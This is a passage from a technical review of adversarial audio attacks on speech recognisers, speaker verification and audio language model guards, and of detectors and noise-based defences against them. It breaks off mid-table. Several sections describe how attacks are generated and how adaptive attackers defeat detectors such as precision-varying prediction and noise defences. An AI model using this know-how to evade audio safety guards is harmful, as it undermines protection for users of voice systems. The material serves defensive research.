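Neural networks can now generate some attacks in milliseconds. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network to alter the compressed representation inside the DAC codec, which then decodes the result into sound. The network makes each attack in one pass instead of adjusting it over many rounds. Against a classifier of spoken commands, it took 6.7 milliseconds per sample and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen word 78% of the time. The Carlini and Wagner method took 13.3 seconds with 50 rounds of adjustment and succeeded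 66% of the time.

This comparison leaves out the time needed to train the generator to fool a particular victim model. The tests also covered only models that classify sounds or verify speakers. For attacks that make a recogniser write a chosen sentence, Pizarro and colleagues still used 4,000 rounds per recording. If each round includes one pass of about 0.027 seconds, the passes take nearly two minutes, not counting the time spent calculating how to adjust the sound.

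Fast generation doesn't solve the problem of unknown attacks, because a detector may learn only one generator's traces. Speed also helps attackers, who could use a fast generator on live speech, where a method that takes minutes would be useless.

### Precision-varying prediction

Pizarro and colleagues' detector, precision-varying prediction (PVP), avoids the computation needed to make attacks or rebuild sound. It runs the same recogniser on the same recording three times, storing the neural network's numbers in a different format each time. The formats are FP32, FP16 and BF16. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and is the most exact. The other two use 16 bits. FP16 has fewer digits and a smaller range than FP32, while BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but has even fewer digits than FP16.

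These rounding differences rarely affect the recognition of ordinary speech. For the recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, the word error rate on clean English recordings changed by at most 0.02 percentage points between formats. One older type of recogniser was less stable. A version trained in FP16 had an error rate of 2.9% in that format and 5.8% in BF16.

An attack tuned to one number format often fails in another. When a version of Whisper was attacked in FP32, every transcript matched the attacker's sentence exactly. Compared with that sentence, 79% of the words were wrong in FP16 and 66% were wrong in BF16.

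PVP calculates the word error rate between each pair of transcripts and averages the three results. Suppose two transcripts agree and the third differs from each of them by 60%. The score is then

(0% + 60% + 60%) / 3 = 40%

The detector flags a recording if its score falls outside the usual range for benign speech. Setting this range requires benign recordings (200 in the English test) but no examples of attacks. All three passes can use one copy of the model, since only the precision of the calculations changes.

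The English test used targeted attacks of two kinds, the Carlini and Wagner method and a version hidden by a model of hearing. The table gives the range of AUCs over three versions of each recogniser, trained in different formats:

| Recogniser | PVP | Noise flooding | Partial transcripts | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent encoder and decoder | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
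| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

PVP beat noise flooding on the first two recognisers. It also took about a ninetieth of the time on the one model that the researchers timed. It did worse on the Transformer and on Whisper, the two designs closest to current practice. Attacks that were hidden using a model of hearing were especially hard to detect on the Transformer (AUC of 0.63 to 0.64) because many of them still worked after a change of precision.

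DistriBlock was usually more accurate than PVP and can use the probabilities from the recogniser's normal pass, so an operator with access to them has little reason to choose PVP alone. PVP suits an operator who can set the precision but sees only transcripts. Partial transcripts also did well on Whisper, but that method failed on recordings of one or two words, which the researchers had to leave out. This is a serious limitation for a device that responds to short commands.

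An adaptive attacker can defeat PVP by optimising the perturbation for all three formats at once. In tests on German speech, every such attack produced the target sentence, and PVP's AUC fell from between 0.86 and 0.94 to 0.47 or 0.48, which is no better than guessing. The perturbation had to be only slightly louder than in ordinary attacks, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 to 2.4 dB.

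Pizarro and colleagues also combined PVP with DistriBlock. One version reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 against unaware attackers. Adaptive attackers reduced this to 0.63 or 0.64, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of only 8 to 10 dB. Another version forced them down to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, where the perturbation is nearly as strong as the speech or slightly stronger. A person would easily hear such an attack, but the detector still performed close to chance, so this offers little protection to a system that acts on commands when nobody is listening.

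### What a voice assistant can afford

A voice assistant has to answer quickly, often with limited memory. A streaming recogniser processes speech as the user talks, so little work remains when the user stops. According to *Hearing the Unspoken*, production systems typically take from several hundred milliseconds to nearly a second to decide that someone has finished speaking. A detector that finishes within that time need not delay the answer.

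Nielsen and Tan's detector fits this pattern well because it can score each 512-millisecond block as soon as it is complete. Some comparison detectors need the whole recording. WaveGuard's filter, for example, sets its cut-off frequencies from the median over all frames. Quantisation can process each sample as it arrives, but the assistant must then run two recognition streams in parallel.

If a detector starts only when the user stops speaking, its delay is roughly the processing time per second of sound multiplied by the length of the recording. Based on Bai and colleagues' measurements on the L40S, the delay for a five-second command would be 0.07 seconds for their noise predictor, 0.25 seconds for one-step AudioPure and 5.4 seconds for the version that adapts to each recording. Delays would be longer on a phone or smart speaker, which has a much slower processor.

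An operator could reduce the average computation per recording by running a small trained detector first. If it sent only the most suspicious 5% of recordings to WaveGuard, the extra recognition passes would fall from one per recording to one per 20 recordings. However, WaveGuard would not check any attack that the first detector missed.

Guard models for audio language models provide further measurements. They screen speech for malicious requests rather than perturbations, but they occupy the same place in the system. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports these times for one such guard:

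| Hardware | Classification only | With a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
| Nvidia RTX A4000 | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Apple M2 Pro (processor only) | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

On many systems, classification alone would finish during the pause at the end of a command, even without a GPU. Producing a transcript as well could take up most of that pause.

The delay matters less when the victim model is slow. Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 0.136 seconds for a guard called VoiceShield, while the audio language models took 2.1 to 5.8 seconds to respond. For requests that all ten models answered, the guard raised the average total time from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds. For requests that all ten rejected, the average fell from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds, because the guard blocked 46% of them and the models did not have to generate replies to those. These totals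 include the time a separate model took to judge each response, a step an ordinary assistant would not need. Feng and colleagues did not test deployed real-time assistants, where streaming may change both the delay and the time saved.

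## How does background noise affect detection?

Background noise can hide a perturbation from a detector, and it can also stop the attack from working.

### How strong the noise is compared with the perturbation

Suppose that a perturbation lies 29 dB below the speech, about the level of the reverberation-like attacks on audio language models, and that room noise lies 10 dB below the speech. The noise is then 19 dB stronger than the perturbation. If the perturbation lies P dB below the speech and the noise N dB below it, the ratio is

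noise power / perturbation power = 10^((P − N)/10)

For a perturbation at 29 dB, this gives:

| Signal-to-noise ratio of the background | Noise power relative to perturbation | Rise in background power due to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 8 times | 13% |
| 15 dB | 25 times | 4% |
| 10 dB | 79 times | 1.3% |
| 5 dB | 251 times | 0.4% |
| 0 dB | 794 times | 0.13% |

A rise of 1.3% is no larger than chance variation. Even in steady random noise with a flat spectrum, the total power of a 512-millisecond block (8,192 samples) typically differs from its average by about 1.6%, and real noise varies far more. A detector that measured only total power would have little chance of detecting adversarial audio at 10 dB and almost none at 0 dB.

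The balance within a single frequency band can be very different. Suppose that the noise has 79 times the power of the perturbation overall, but only 0.1% of the noise power lies above 4,000 Hz, compared with half of the perturbation's power. The ratio above 4,000 Hz is then

79 × 0.001 / 0.5 ≈ 0.16

so the perturbation is about six times as strong as the noise there. If half of the noise power also lay above 4,000 Hz, the noise would be 79 times as strong as the perturbation in that range too. Since perturbations affect a signal broadly, like white noise, according to *NCCR*, background noise that is weak at high frequencies should leave much of the evidence intact.

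### Detection in six kinds of noise

Nielsen and Tan tested how background noise affects detection by mixing it into benign recordings and into recordings altered by a white-box attack on DeepSpeech. They used six types of noise. Four came from *DEMAND* (Thiemann, Ito and Vincent, 2013), a public collection recorded in and around the French city of Rennes: a public bus, a kitchen where someone was preparing food, a busy office cafeteria and a town square full of tourists. The other two were babble, the sound of many people talking at once, and speech-shaped noise, which is random noise with the average spectrum of speech.

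The researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of six noise types, five signal-to-noise ratios and five feature sets. That makes 150 combinations, and they trained each one five times. Every detector faced the same type and level of noise in testing as in training, although the noise came from a different part of the recording. These are the average AUCs for babble:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Mel | Inverse Mel | Gammatone | Inverse Gammatone | Linear |
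|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.838 | 0.955 | 0.901 |
| 15 dB | 0.798 | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| 10 dB | 0.706 | 0.878 | 0.668 | 0.901 | 0.780 |
| 5 dB | 0.621 | 0.793 | 0.576 | 0.806 | 0.702 |
| 0 dB | 0.533 | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.687 | 0.573 |

At 0 dB, the detector with Mel features was close to guessing. The AUC of the one with inverse Gammatone features fell from 0.981 in clean audio to 0.69, meaning that it correctly ranked 69% of pairs of one benign and one adversarial block, far too few for practical use. If the scores of benign and adversarial blocks follow bell curves of equal width, setting this detector to catch 95% of adversarial blocks would make it also flag about 10% of benign blocks in clean audio, 43% with babble at 10 dB and 83% with babble at 0 dB.

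The type of noise mattered as much as its level. Averaged over the five signal-to-noise ratios, the AUCs were:

| Noise | Mel | Inverse Mel | Gammatone | Inverse Gammatone | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.886 | 0.937 | 0.841 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| Town square | 0.738 | 0.860 | 0.715 | 0.869 | 0.843 |
| Babble | 0.705 | 0.840 | 0.671 | 0.860 | 0.763 |
| Speech-shaped | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.603 | 0.890 | 0.699 |
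| Cafeteria | 0.640 | 0.712 | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.699 |
| Kitchen | 0.698 | 0.609 | 0.675 | 0.615 | 0.702 |
| All six | 0.719 | 0.780 | 0.688 | 0.813 | 0.771 |

Inverse Gammatone features had the best overall average, and Nielsen and Tan suggest this is because Gammatone filter banks are known to cope well with noise. However, ordinary Gammatone features did worse than Mel features in every type of noise. The lead of inverse Gammatone over inverse Mel features comes almost entirely from speech-shaped noise, without which their averages would be 0.797 and 0.792. The experiment gives good reason to prefer an inverse filter bank in most kinds of noise, but little reason to choose between inverse Gammatone and inverse Mel.

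### Why kitchen noise does more harm than bus noise

With inverse Gammatone features, the results at each noise level were:

| Noise | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.816 |
| Town square | 0.969 | 0.946 | 0.906 | 0.843 | 0.682 |
| Speech-shaped | 0.968 | 0.947 | 0.926 | 0.862 | 0.747 |
| Babble | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.806 | 0.687 |
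| Cafeteria | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.735 | 0.574 | 0.513 |
| Kitchen | 0.806 | 0.653 | 0.563 | 0.548 | 0.502 |

The detector did no worse with bus noise as strong as the speech (0.816 at 0 dB) than with kitchen noise at a hundredth of that power (0.806 at 20 dB). An operator therefore can't predict how well the detector will work from the signal-to-noise ratio alone.

Nielsen and Tan found that the long-term spectrum of the kitchen noise was much flatter than that of the other noises, which they use to explain why linear features did best there. A flat spectrum has relatively more energy at high frequencies, so it probably masks the part of the perturbation that inverse filter banks are good at detecting. In kitchen noise at 10 dB, even ordinary Mel features beat inverse ones, with an AUC of 0.692 against 0.562.

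The explanation for bus noise is more speculative, because neither Nielsen and Tan nor Thiemann and colleagues publish its spectrum. Engines and tyres mostly produce low rumbling, which would leave the high frequencies fairly clear. Steadiness may also matter, since kitchen noise probably includes sudden clatter, which a detector could confuse with an irregular perturbation, while a moving bus makes a steadier sound. A researcher could separate the two explanations by filtering the bus noise to match the kitchen noise's spectrum and repeating the test.

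### Noise that was missing from training

Matched training is a favourable test, since a phone or smart speaker may be in a kitchen one minute and a car the next. Nielsen and Tan therefore also trained detectors on some kinds of noise and tested them on others, using all five signal-to-noise ratios for training. The average AUCs were:

| Noise in training | Noise in testing | Mel | Inverse Mel | Gammatone | Inverse Gammatone | Linear |
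|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five other types | Babble | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.692 | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Babble | The five other types | 0.623 | 0.705 | 0.536 | 0.747 | 0.698 |
| None | All six types | 0.732 | 0.719 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.753 |

With inverse Gammatone features, a detector trained without babble noise did only slightly worse on babble than one trained on babble at the matching level, with an average AUC of 0.819 compared with 0.860. The two were nearly equal at 20 dB (0.954 and 0.955), but the gap was wider at 0 dB (0.630 and 0.687). A detector trained only on babble averaged 0.747 on the other five noise types, compared with 0.803 for detectors matched to those types.

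Nielsen and Tan conclude that training on many noise types works better than training on one type or on clean audio. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the three rows use different test noise. Babble is one of the easier types for inverse features, and only the second and third rows include kitchen noise in testing. With Mel and linear features, the detector trained on clean audio had the highest average of the three. The published results also leave only babble out of training, so they don't show how a broadly trained detector would handle unfamiliar noise with a flat spectrum.

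### Missed attacks that no longer work

Nielsen and Tan added the noise after the attack was complete, and they did not check whether DeepSpeech still produced the attacker's sentence. This is the main limitation of their experiment, because missing an attack does no harm if the noise has already stopped it from working. They acknowledge that noise lowers the attack success rate and leave a systematic study of this to future work.

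For example, suppose noise disables 80 of 100 attacks and a detector catches 60 of the 100. If those 60 include 18 of the 20 attacks that still work, two harmful recordings get through, but if they include only eight, twelve get through. The detection rate is 60% in both cases. An operator needs to know the share of working attacks that the detector misses, and the AUCs for noisy audio don't provide it.

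It also matters whether the noise is present before the attacker tunes the perturbation. In Nielsen and Tan's experiment, the noise disturbs a perturbation that was tuned to a cleaner recording. An attacker who sends a file directly to a recogniser can instead start with a noisy recording and tune the perturbation to the speech and noise together. The noise then helps hide the perturbation without weakening the attack.

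In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues tested detection on German recordings from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection that includes some recordings with background noise and echo. Attacks on their recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 produced the attacker's sentence every time. PVP, their comparison detector based on numerical precision, did about as well on these recordings as against the same type of attack on clean English audiobooks, where its AUC was 0.86 to 0.92. Everyday recording conditions therefore did not noticeably weaken PVP, although the researchers did not measure or vary the noise.

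### Adding noise on purpose

If noise can disable an attack, a defender can add some before the sound reaches the victim model. Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, tested this on DeepSpeech with the Carlini and Wagner attack. They measured how similar transcripts remained after they added random noise of different strengths. A useful defence keeps the similarity high for benign speech and low for adversarial recordings. The table gives the similarity in per cent for three speech collections, one of which, TIMIT, consists of sentences read by 630 American speakers:

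| Noise intensity | TIMIT, benign | TIMIT, adversarial | LibriSpeech, benign | LibriSpeech, adversarial | Common Voice, benign | Common Voice, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.8 | 81.0 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 0 | 98.4 | 0 | 92.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 80.2 | 0 | 97.2 | 0 | 88.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 62.9 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 | 83.6 | 0 |
| 500 | 29.6 | 0.4 | 87.7 | 0 | 71.3 | 0 |

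Noise with an intensity of about 50 removed most of the attacks' effect, but it also degraded benign speech, slightly for LibriSpeech and considerably for TIMIT. With Gaussian noise of intensity 50, the adversarial similarity was zero for all three collections, and the benign similarity was between 82.8% and 97.4%. The paper's abstract gives a similarity of 99.68% for benign speech, but this figure is for LibriSpeech at an intensity of 10, which had almost no effect on the attacks.

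These results suggest that many of the attacks in Nielsen and Tan's noisy recordings had already failed. If the intensity of Gaussian noise is its typical size on the 16-bit scale, and speech has a typical size of 1,500 on that scale, noise of intensity 50 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. At 20 dB, the mildest condition Nielsen and Tan tested, the noise would be three times as large. However, Dong and colleagues added noise at all frequencies. Noise concentrated at low frequencies, as bus noise may be, could leave more of a perturbation intact, so the attack might still work and still be detectable.

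Dong and colleagues also attacked a classifier of single spoken commands with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. Gaussian noise had these effects:

| Noise intensity | Attack success rate | Accuracy on benign commands |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 11.6% | 93.2% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 90.8% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 86.0% |

Here, about one attack in nine still worked at a noise intensity of 50, and reducing that to one in fifty lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The right amount of noise depends on the strength of the perturbation, which the defender doesn't know in advance. The same step can also serve as a comparison detector. The researchers report a detection rate of up to 94%, but they did not test the detector against an adaptive attacker.

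### Noise in the Mel spectrogram

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* adds the noise at a different stage, to the Mel spectrogram before a neural vocoder rebuilds the waveform. It adds more noise to the lower frequency bands, where perturbations were strongest in 100 samples from a non-targeted attack.

The tests used 500 LibriSpeech recordings and the recogniser DeepSpeech 2, which the researchers retrained to cope with rebuilt speech. They compared the method with plain noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, where the recogniser averages its output over five passes with different noise. The word error rates under a targeted attack were:

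| Defence | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 30 dB | Attack at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 91.4% | 102.5% |
| Plain noise, five passes | 15.7% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| Rebuilding from Mel | 14.8% | 50.5% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| Rebuilding with Mel noise | 16.0% | 19.9% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript may contain extra words. Plain noise worked when it was much stronger than the perturbation. It had about 316 times the power of the 40 dB attack and 32 times that of the 30 dB attack. It had only three times the power of the 20 dB attack, which still did great damage. Noise in the Mel spectrogram helped more against this louder attack.

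Both methods made transcripts of benign audio noticeably worse. With Mel noise, the recogniser got about five more words wrong in every 100, an increase of nearly half. Most of that increase came from rebuilding the sound, which alone gave an error rate of 14.8%. Adding the noise raised it to 16.0%. A different vocoder, which already takes random noise as an input, gave good protection without Mel noise. With that vocoder, the word error rate under one non-targeted attack was 39.2% without Mel noise and 40.5% with it.

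The best distribution of noise across frequency bands depended heavily on the attack. Compared with equal noise in every band, concentrating the noise where perturbations tend to be strong reduced the word error rate from 64.0% to 52.4% against an attack that limits the perturbation's total energy. The same change raised the rate from 25.8% to 65.6% against an attack that limits the perturbation of each sample. A defender who shapes the noise to suit one attack may therefore lose protection against another.

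An attacker can also prepare for random noise added by the defender. The attacker doesn't know the exact noise in advance, but can simulate many examples and look for a perturbation that works on average. Averaging over five random draws of noise raised the word error rate under the energy-limited attack from 52.4% to 63.3%, compared with 87.9% for the undefended recogniser.

In speaker verification, Bai and colleagues found a larger weakness in 2026. Under an adaptive attack, the equal error rate was 41.6% with plain added noise and 10.4% with the diffusion method AudioPure. Without added noise, the system's error rate on the recordings tuned to the noise defence was only 2.4%. Comparing scores with and without noise might reveal such an attack, unless the attacker tuned the recording to pass in both conditions.

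### False alarms on noisy benign speech

Noise may make a missed attack harmless, but it doesn't reduce the harm of a false alarm. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro et al., 2023) tested whether detectors mistake noisy benign speech for attacks by mixing benign recordings with sounds from a collection of 929 background noises. The noise was strong, with average segmental signal-to-noise ratios between −3.7 and 5.3 dB, depending on the speech collection. An English recogniser's word error rate rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, and an Italian one's from 15.7% to 31.7%.

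The targeted attacks in this test had no added noise. The average AUCs over seven recognisers were:

| Detector | Clean benign speech | Noisy benign speech |
|---|---|---|
| Noise flooding | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Partial transcripts | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DistriBlock with a simple threshold | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| DistriBlock with a neural network | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The losses are much smaller than those of Nielsen and Tan's trained detectors at similar noise levels, but the tests measure different things. Here only the benign speech had added noise, so the attacks were as easy to detect as before. Noise flooding did better with the noise, but the noise itself may have helped it tell benign speech from attacks, so the result doesn't show that noise would help in practice.

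The filtering check that Pizarro and colleagues use against adaptive attacks also lost little accuracy. For attacks that had targeted the neural network, the check's average accuracy fell from 97.2% with clean benign speech to 95.1% with noisy benign speech.

In 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, false positives were far more common on YouTube recordings than on clean audiobooks, both for their own one-class detector and for a comparison detector that rebuilds speech with a vocoder. The comparison detector's false positive rate was 17.3% on the YouTube recordings and 5.2% on the audiobooks. The YouTube recordings differ in compression and recording equipment as well as noise, so noise may account for only part of the increase.

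### Attacks played through loudspeakers

An attacker who can't send a file directly has to play it aloud. The loudspeaker, room and microphone then alter the perturbation, and background noise mixes with it. Wang and colleagues measured how many attacks survived playback, using three loudspeakers and three phones placed 30 centimetres apart. The white-box attack success rate fell from 100% to 33.5% for a speaker-verification model that works directly on the waveform, but stayed at 100% for one that uses Mel cepstral features. The researchers think cepstral features are less sensitive to playback distortion, which would also preserve the perturbation's effect.

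Attackers can also prepare for playback by simulating it while they make the attack. When Wang and colleagues did this with a neural network, the attack's success rate against the waveform model doubled to 66.9%. They made all the recordings in a soundproof studio to keep out environmental noise, so their results don't cover playback in a noisy room.

A small test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) shows that attacks on speech recognisers can also survive playback. The researchers played recordings through a loudspeaker to a smartphone facing it in the same room. The recogniser's word error rate was 7.45% for unaltered recordings and 78.23% for adversarial ones. The researchers left tests with different rooms, distances and background noise to future work.

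Attacks that survive playback may be easier to detect than the quiet ones in Nielsen and Tan's experiment. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that listeners can typically hear such attacks, and explores ways to make them less noticeable. If background noise is 10 dB below the speech, a perturbation 15 dB below the speech has about a third of the noise's power, while one 29 dB below has only about an eightieth. To measure how much a louder perturbation helps a detector, researchers would have to play attacks in rooms with measured noise and count only the missed recordings that still fooled the victim model.

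## Why are detections harder to explain when noise is louder?

An operator who receives an alarm may want to know what in the recording caused it. A person may be able to see the trace of the attack in a waveform or spectrogram, or an attribution map may show which parts of the input contributed most to the detector's decision. The map can highlight a region where a person sees no trace of the attack, because a detector can rely on patterns that people can't see.

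No published study appears to have measured how the quality of explanations for adversarial-audio detectors changes with the signal-to-noise ratio. The claim that noise makes detections harder to explain is therefore an inference from one published pair of noisy spectrograms, tests of attribution maps in other audio tasks, and the loss of detection accuracy in noise.

### What a person can see

Nielsen and Tan published spectrograms of the sentence "I don't know you from Adam" with and without a white-box attack, both in clean audio and with babble at 10 dB. The attack is visible at high frequencies in the clean audio, but they found it clearly harder to spot with babble. This is their impression of a single sentence, and they compared the altered version with the benign one, but an operator would not have the benign version. The best classifier still had an AUC of 0.90 in the same noise.

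Noise hides the trace because a spectrogram usually shows the logarithm of the power. If a band already has power b and the perturbation adds power p, the band becomes brighter by

10 log₁₀(1 + p/b) decibels

Suppose that p is 10 units and the speech in the band also has 10 units. An image that spreads 80 dB over 256 shades has about 0.31 dB per shade, which gives:

| Background noise in the band | Rise due to the perturbation | Change in the image |
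|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 dB | About 10 shades |
| 100 units | 0.38 dB | About 1 shade |
| 1,000 units | 0.04 dB | A seventh of a shade |

Random noise also varies from point to point, typically by about 5.6 dB in a single frame, so a viewer or a classifier has to average over many points to notice a small, steady rise. Averaging about four independent points reduces the typical error to the size of a 3 dB rise. Reducing it to the size of a 0.04 dB rise takes about 17,000 points, but the whole spectrogram of a 512-millisecond block has only about 8,000.

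A plot of the waveform shows even less, because it does not separate frequencies. A perturbation 29 dB below the speech has about 3.5% of the speech's amplitude, so it is visible mainly in the pauses. Noise 10 dB below the speech has about 32% of the speech's amplitude and fills those pauses.

Research on deepfakes suggests that faint traces are hard to find in an image even without added noise. In *GRIDEX*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided each spectrogram of vocoder-generated speech into 16 cells and asked four general vision-language models to pick the three that differed most from the real recording. The models found 19% to 24% of the right cells, while random guessing would find 19%. A model the researchers trained for this task did substantially better.

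### A projection that hides what a classifier finds

Nielsen and Tan also looked for visible structure in the features. Each block has 31 × 20 = 620 cepstral coefficients, so it is a point in 620-dimensional space. They used t-SNE to plot up to 3,500 of these points in two dimensions so that nearby points stay close together. Black-box attacks separated well from benign audio, but white-box attacks were much more mixed with it. With Mel features, a classifier trained on both types still had similar AUCs of 0.964 for white-box attacks and 0.974 for black-box attacks.

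The researchers call this surprising, but t-SNE receives no labels and preserves the overall closeness between samples, which depends mostly on differences in speech. A classifier can learn to ignore those differences.

For example, suppose all 620 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises 20 of them by 1. The squared distance between two benign blocks averages 2 × 620 = 1,240, with a standard deviation of about 70. Between a benign and an adversarial block it averages 1,260, and this increase of 20 is too small to notice against a variation of 70. But a classifier that adds up only the 20 affected features would separate the two kinds of block with an AUC of 0.999.

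An operator may therefore be unable to see the evidence for a correct verdict even in clean audio. Noise makes the features vary more, so they are even less likely to form visible groups.

### How attribution maps work

An attribution map assigns a number to each point of the detector's input. Let D(X) be the detector's score for a spectrogram X. The simplest gradient-based map calculates

∂D / ∂X(t, f)

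which is how fast the score would change if the energy at time t and frequency f rose slightly. Some methods multiply this gradient by the input itself. Others, such as GradSHAP, average gradients at several points between the recording and a set of reference inputs.

Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer. It weights each of the layer's outputs by its average gradient, adds them up, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the spectrogram. The map is coarse because the layer has few positions. The last convolutional layer in Nielsen and Tan's detector has only 28 × 4.

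Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. Starting at the output, it passes each unit's relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i, and cᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i passed to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and received contributions of 2 and 1, the two units below it get 0.6 and 0.3. In the basic method, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the spectrogram.

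For detectors that use cepstral features, the calculation has to continue back through the cosine transform to the band energies. Each cepstral coefficient mixes all the frequency bands, so a map over coefficients doesn't show which frequencies mattered.

Even then, the map shows only where the model is sensitive. *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, a 2026 paper on explaining speech deepfake detection, points out that highlighted regions do not show what evidence in the speech supports the model's decision. Grad-CAM may also reflect correlated features, such as a sound's length or pitch.

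### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can check a map if they know what caused the decision. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, added random noise to speech between randomly chosen start and end times. They trained a network to detect the noise, then made a GradSHAP map of its decision. In the example they show, the map clearly highlights the part of the recording that contains the noise.

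Yet the same map did poorly on a standard measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = score for the whole sound − score after removing the highlighted parts

A large drop in the network's score means that the highlighted parts mattered. The map covered only part of the noise, so the network could still detect what remained. If the score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, for example, faithfulness is 0.01 even though the map highlights the right place.

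Gupta and colleagues also studied AI-generated voices. Their detectors were almost 100% accurate, but the maps were hard to read because nobody knew in advance where the evidence should be. The original maps had average faithfulness scores of 0.002 or less. Extending the highlighted areas to whole phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, raised the best scores to 0.10 for one speech generator and 0.40 for another. Removing randomly chosen phonemes gave scores of 0.04 and 0.27, so part of the improvement came from removing larger pieces.

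An adversarial perturbation is more like the voice example than the planted noise, because it is faint and can extend over the whole recording. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. They attacked a model that predicts whether music contains singing, then tested whether LIME, an explanation method, could find the perturbation. LIME was explaining the attacked model's error rather than a detector's alarm, but the researchers knew exactly what had changed, so they could check the explanations.

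LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It divided each spectrogram into 20 segments, hid random selections of them 8,192 times, and fitted a weighted sum to the model's outputs. The weights show which segments seem to affect the output. When the researchers drew obvious shapes on a spectrogram to fool the model, LIME identified those shapes.

It did much worse on perturbations made with the Carlini and Wagner method. The researchers added back only the three segments of the perturbation that LIME ranked highest, and these changed the model's answer in just 21% to 53% of cases. They then used every segment with a positive LIME weight and compared the result with the same number of segments where the perturbation was strongest:

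| Attack | Change in the model's answer | Success with LIME's segments | Success with the strongest segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the waveform | No singing → singing | 86% | 99% |
| On the waveform | Singing → no singing | 49% | 74% |
| On the spectrogram | No singing → singing | 91% | 98% |
| On the spectrogram | Singing → no singing | 44% | 55% |

An operator couldn't use the strongest segments, because finding them requires the original recording. In another test, perturbing a single segment was enough to change the model's answer. LIME picked that segment in fewer than half of the excerpts, compared with one in 20 for random guessing. LIME also scores how well its weighted sum matches the model, but this score was nearly as high for wrong explanations as for right ones, so it was little help in identifying the wrong ones.

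Deepfake research offers similar evidence for other methods. In *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) checked explanations against the known location of the evidence and found that SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation struggled to be accurate. Adversarial audio suits this kind of test because a researcher who makes the attack has both the original and the altered recording. Repeating the comparison at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB would measure the effect of noise directly.

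### Maps of noisy recordings

In *Listen to Interpret*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) tried to turn an attribution map of a classifier's decision into something people could hear. They added white noise to recordings of everyday sounds, such as a rooster, at the same strength as the sound (0 dB signal-to-noise ratio). They then kept the parts of the Mel spectrogram that the map highlighted and converted them back to sound. The map was brightest at the rooster's frequencies, but the rebuilt sound still contained considerable noise.

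The researchers give two reasons. First, the method stretches information from a small internal layer over the full spectrogram, so the map is smooth and also covers points between the important ones. Second, the Mel spectrogram loses further detail. The map could therefore mark roughly the right evidence and still be a poor filter.

Other methods work better on noisy recordings. Parekh and colleagues built explanations from a dictionary of learned sound patterns, and the rooster came out almost free of noise. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes a method based on wavelets (short waves of different lengths) that almost completely removed chirping birds from a recording in which a classifier had recognised a crow.

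These successes may not apply to adversarial audio, since a rooster and a crow sound very different from the noise around them. In New York street recordings, Parekh and colleagues got good explanations for dogs, music and alarms, but the quality varied for engines and power saws, which resemble the background. A perturbation that sounds like a steady hiss would probably be at least as hard to explain.

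Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, measured explanations of a classifier of everyday sounds at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 dB. Their own method, L-MAC, trains a second network to choose the parts of a spectrogram that the classifier needs. The table shows how often the highlighted parts alone led the classifier to the same answer as the whole recording:

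| Explanation method | With white noise | With added speech |
|---|---|---|
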